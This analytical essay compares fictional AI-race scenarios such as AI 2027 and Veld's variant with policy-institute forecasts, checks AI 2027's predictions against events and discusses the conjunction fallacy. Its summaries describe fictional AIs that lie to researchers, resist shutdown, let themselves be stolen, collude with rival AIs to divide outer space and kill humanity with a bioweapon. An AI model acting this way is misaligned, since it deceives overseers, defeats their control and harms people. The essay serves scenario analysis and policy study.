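*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. OpenBrain mainly reinvests the work of its models, each of which helps to design the next. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI, by January 2027 three times as fast, and by September about 50 times as fast. The company keeps its best models for its own research and gives up the income it could earn by selling them.

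China merges its AI companies into a single project around a fictional company, DeepCent, and steals OpenBrain's model in February 2027. The United States tries to sabotage DeepCent in return and fails. The theft gives China a frontier model almost at once, but in August DeepCent is still working at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has about half as much computing power. In Sytsma's model, too, a lead in technology is worth less to a country that is short of hardware. Some Chinese officials want to act against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. Others ask for an arms control treaty, but Washington shows no interest.

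Researchers then discover that OpenBrain's AI has been lying to them, and the story splits. In one ending, the United States keeps racing, deploys the AI throughout its government and armed forces, and quickly builds robots. Once the AI has enough robots, it kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the United States combines its leading projects and builds a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. China also has a superintelligence, but it is weaker and has its own goals. The American side gives it resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation.

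So the winner is an AI in the first ending and a small committee in the second. The summary of AI 2027 still includes a version of the one-country scenario. It predicts that the leading country will by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage, and that the race will therefore end in war, a deal or "effective surrender".

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published by the AI Futures Project in January 2026, changes two of the story's assumptions. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind, and its AI resists being shut down. The AI lets Chinese hackers steal it and then forms an alliance with China's AI, much as Colossus does with Guardian. Later it publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination.

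The United States responds by offering other countries 15 percent of its AI computing power if they accept inspections. It also offers its closest allies votes on the most important decisions about its AI. More than a dozen countries, including India and Brazil, refuse. Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States does not stop. The AIs then secretly agree to divide outer space. The two AIs with their own goals get three quarters of it, and the American AI gets the rest. Governments sign a public treaty limiting AI, and decades later the world's countries join a government led by the United States.

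Of these stories, this one comes closest to a victory for one country. But the United States wins because its AI helps overthrow its rivals' governments and the rivals' own AIs have betrayed them, with faster economic growth playing little part.

Policy institutes usually write several short scenarios instead of one long story. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Canadian government held in Ottawa in March 2025, with about 30 participants. Its five scenarios for 2030 depend on how fast AI improves, whether people can control it and how many developers are at the frontier. The main danger is global tyranny in "Hyperpower", where a single actor controls the only superintelligence, and war in "Hypercompetition", where there are at least two controllable superintelligences. The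 other three are a stall in progress, advanced AI that falls short of AGI, and a superintelligence that nobody can control.

"Hyperpower" describes the end of the one-country scenario, whether the leader got there through a sudden breakthrough or years of reinvestment. Rivals have much longer to respond to reinvestment than to a breakthrough. The recommended response is international cooperation, with checks to prevent any one leader, faction or country from taking control of AI.

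*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. It sorts them by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. In "Plateau", progress slows, investment dries up, and military planners stop expecting AI to give anyone a decisive edge. In one of its endings, a breakthrough comes late, but competitors hire away the researchers responsible and a rival matches it within four months. In "Big AI", a few companies pull ahead while China lacks hardware and Europe is divided. One of its endings raises the possibility that such companies could become too powerful for governments to challenge.

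RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight futures. They differ mainly in how centralised AGI development is and in whether the United States, its rivals or nobody ends up stronger. Sets of scenarios like this show less of how one event leads to another, but they can include futures in which a lead closes or never matters much.

### How AI 2027 has fared

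Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a firm prediction. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but thought a later date more likely overall. According to a footnote, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving ranged from 2028 to 2035.

Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo, checked the early forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the story's pace, and by July 2026 they had raised the estimate to about 75 percent. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) summarises a later check by MIT Technology Review. The table combines both checks with evidence on China's lag from earlier sections.

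| Forecast in AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a software engineering test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| It is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Its American rivals are 3 to 9 months behind | 0 to 2 months in early 2026 |
| China is about 6 months behind in mid-2026 | 3 to 10 months in late 2026, depending on the measure |
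| US stocks rise 30% in 2026 | They did not |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in 2026 | No such protest |

The forecasts about the technology have been more accurate than those about society. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute makes this criticism in the MIT Technology Review article, and adds that the promised productivity gains have not arrived. The forecasts about society matter more for the one-country scenario, because a country can only outgrow its rivals if better AI raises its output. But AI companies have earned more than the story predicted, so customers are clearly finding some use for their products.

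The story gets the balance of hardware about right. In August 2027, its American companies have seven times as much computing power as China, and Parrack estimates a ninefold lead for late 2026. But the story's Chinese companies begin to merge in the summer of 2026, while the real ones were still competing with one another at the end of that year. The theft and the choice between racing and slowing down are set in 2027, so nobody can check them against events yet.

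The authors have since moved their dates both later and earlier. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to automate coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. By spring, Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

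The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose it. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

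Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. By their calculation, AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, a level the story did not reach until five months later. They called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. They were right to change their minds, but the surprise also shows how poorly their model predicted the following three months, and the forecast for 2027 could move just as far again.

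### Where the stories differ from the analysis

In most of these stories, only two countries matter. In AI 2027, Britain learns little about OpenBrain's best models until August 2027, when the United States gives its closest intelligence partners limited access. Many analyses make the same simplification, including Sytsma's and RAND's prisoner's dilemma paper. But Davidson argues that the other countries could outgrow the United States by trading with one another and excluding it. Veld's variant gives other countries a larger role than most of the stories do. The United States has to pay for their support, and countries that cannot build frontier AI still decide whose AI to use.

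Leads also grow faster in fiction than in the analysis. The Omegas change the world within a few years, and OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year. In Sytsma's simulations, a hundredfold income gap typically takes about ten years to open, even with an intelligence explosion. AI 2027 is mostly about the software part of that process, where rapid change is easier to defend. The large numbers of robots that appear soon afterwards are less plausible, because someone has to build the factories first.

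A short timetable suits a story because the same characters can follow the race from start to finish. It also creates dramatic decisions, such as whether to shut down a dangerous AI. If one country grew a few percentage points faster than its rivals for 20 years, such a decision might never arise for any of them. Officials who have learned about the race from stories may therefore watch for a sudden breakthrough and miss a gradual shift in power.

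Trade gets the least attention. In AI 2027, Taiwan's chip factories matter mainly because China might blockade or invade the island. The story covers in much less depth what suppliers such as Taiwan or the Netherlands could demand for siding with the United States, or what Americans would lose if their companies stopped selling AI abroad. In Tegmark's tale, the Omegas sell to the whole world and nobody learns enough from their products to compete. That is easiest to believe when the products are films, which reveal almost nothing about the AI that made them, whereas rivals could learn much more from an advanced machine.

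The stories disagree most about whether ordinary people benefit. Colossus gives people peace but takes away their freedom. The public does fairly well under the Omegas, who need its support, but doesn't know who is in charge. AI 2027 has one ending in which everyone dies and another in which people enjoy rapid growth because the committee chooses to release its AI to the public. Analysts of the intelligence curse would ask why the committee would keep sharing its AI once it no longer needed anyone's work, taxes or votes.

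None of these plots spends much time on the years when citizens would have to consume less so their country could invest more. An election in the middle of that period would make a good subject for a political novel.

The AI Futures Project has since written *AI 2040*, a story in which governments try to spread the benefits. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with this delay, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Nearly everyone else would depend on what they owned or what the government gave them, so slowing AI down would not settle who received the gains.

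### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second group's estimate was about three times as high. It should have been no higher than the first, because every case in which both events happen is also a case in which relations are suspended. The invasion supplied a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

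A story about an AI race contains many such links. Suppose a reader thinks each of these steps is 80 percent likely if the earlier ones have happened:

1. AI takes over most AI research.
2. An American company gets there first.
3. China steals its model.
4. The American project pulls ahead again anyway.
5. The US government takes control of it.
6. Nobody starts a war before it succeeds.

Each step seems likely, but the chance that all six happen is only 26 percent (0.8 to the sixth power). If the story also gives the month of the theft, and that month has a one in ten chance of being right, the chance that the whole story is right falls below 3 percent.

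However, a story's ending can be more likely than the whole story. The United States could win without China stealing a model, so the third step is unnecessary. Leaving it out raises the chance from 26 to 33 percent if the other steps stay as likely as before, and quite different routes may lead to the same result. It is therefore also a mistake to reject AI 2027 because its details are improbable, and more useful to ask which steps the outcome requires.

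In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that it is still valuable to work through a future in detail and offer specific hypotheses. MIT Technology Review quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who called AI 2027 "Big Tech fan fiction", and Gary Marcus, a longtime sceptic of the AI industry, who called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science."

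We can't judge the forecasts by those labels. The scenario's specific predictions exposed it to more criticism than a vaguer story would, but they also let people check it against events. The forecasting group FutureSearch studied the models behind the scenario before publication. It expected slower progress and thought the scenario far-fetched. A year later, it found many of the predictions "scarily close" to reality.

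### What stories still do well

Fiction has to give characters reasons for what they do, and some of those reasons could be easy to overlook in a formal model that assigns each country a payoff. OpenBrain's leaders and the defence officials who could slow the project down would lose much of their own power by doing so. This gives them a personal reason to continue, separate from the national interest in RAND's game, and it could keep a race going even when both countries would be safer without one. In Veld's variant, governments run an AI they do not trust because they trust the United States even less.

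Writing a sequence of events also exposes steps that an argument has skipped. Kokotajlo admits that in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the dangerous AI "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down, and that a real one would probably resist. Veld wrote his variant partly to fill that gap. He also had to work out how countries could enforce a treaty before they had the right equipment. In his story, making enough chips that can only run approved software takes most of a year, and other ways of checking are not ready at first. Governments therefore shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power for the first few months, and the economy suffers badly. A model that treats verification as either present or absent would leave out this temporary shutdown and the economic damage it causes.

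Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first ending of AI 2027 one period at a time, asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular result. Several times they threw the draft away and started again. They wrote the second ending to show how things might go well, and found it harder to write. Working toward a chosen ending can show what would have to go right. Writing without one is a better test of where a set of assumptions leads, though it still depends on the writers' judgement at every step.

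A writer could apply the second method to the one-country scenario by starting with a country that produces most of the world's output and working backwards. The story would need to explain why voters accepted years of lower consumption, why suppliers kept selling, why no rival copied the technology in time and why nuclear-armed countries tolerated the result. Any question the writer could not answer believably would be a good one for analysts to study next.
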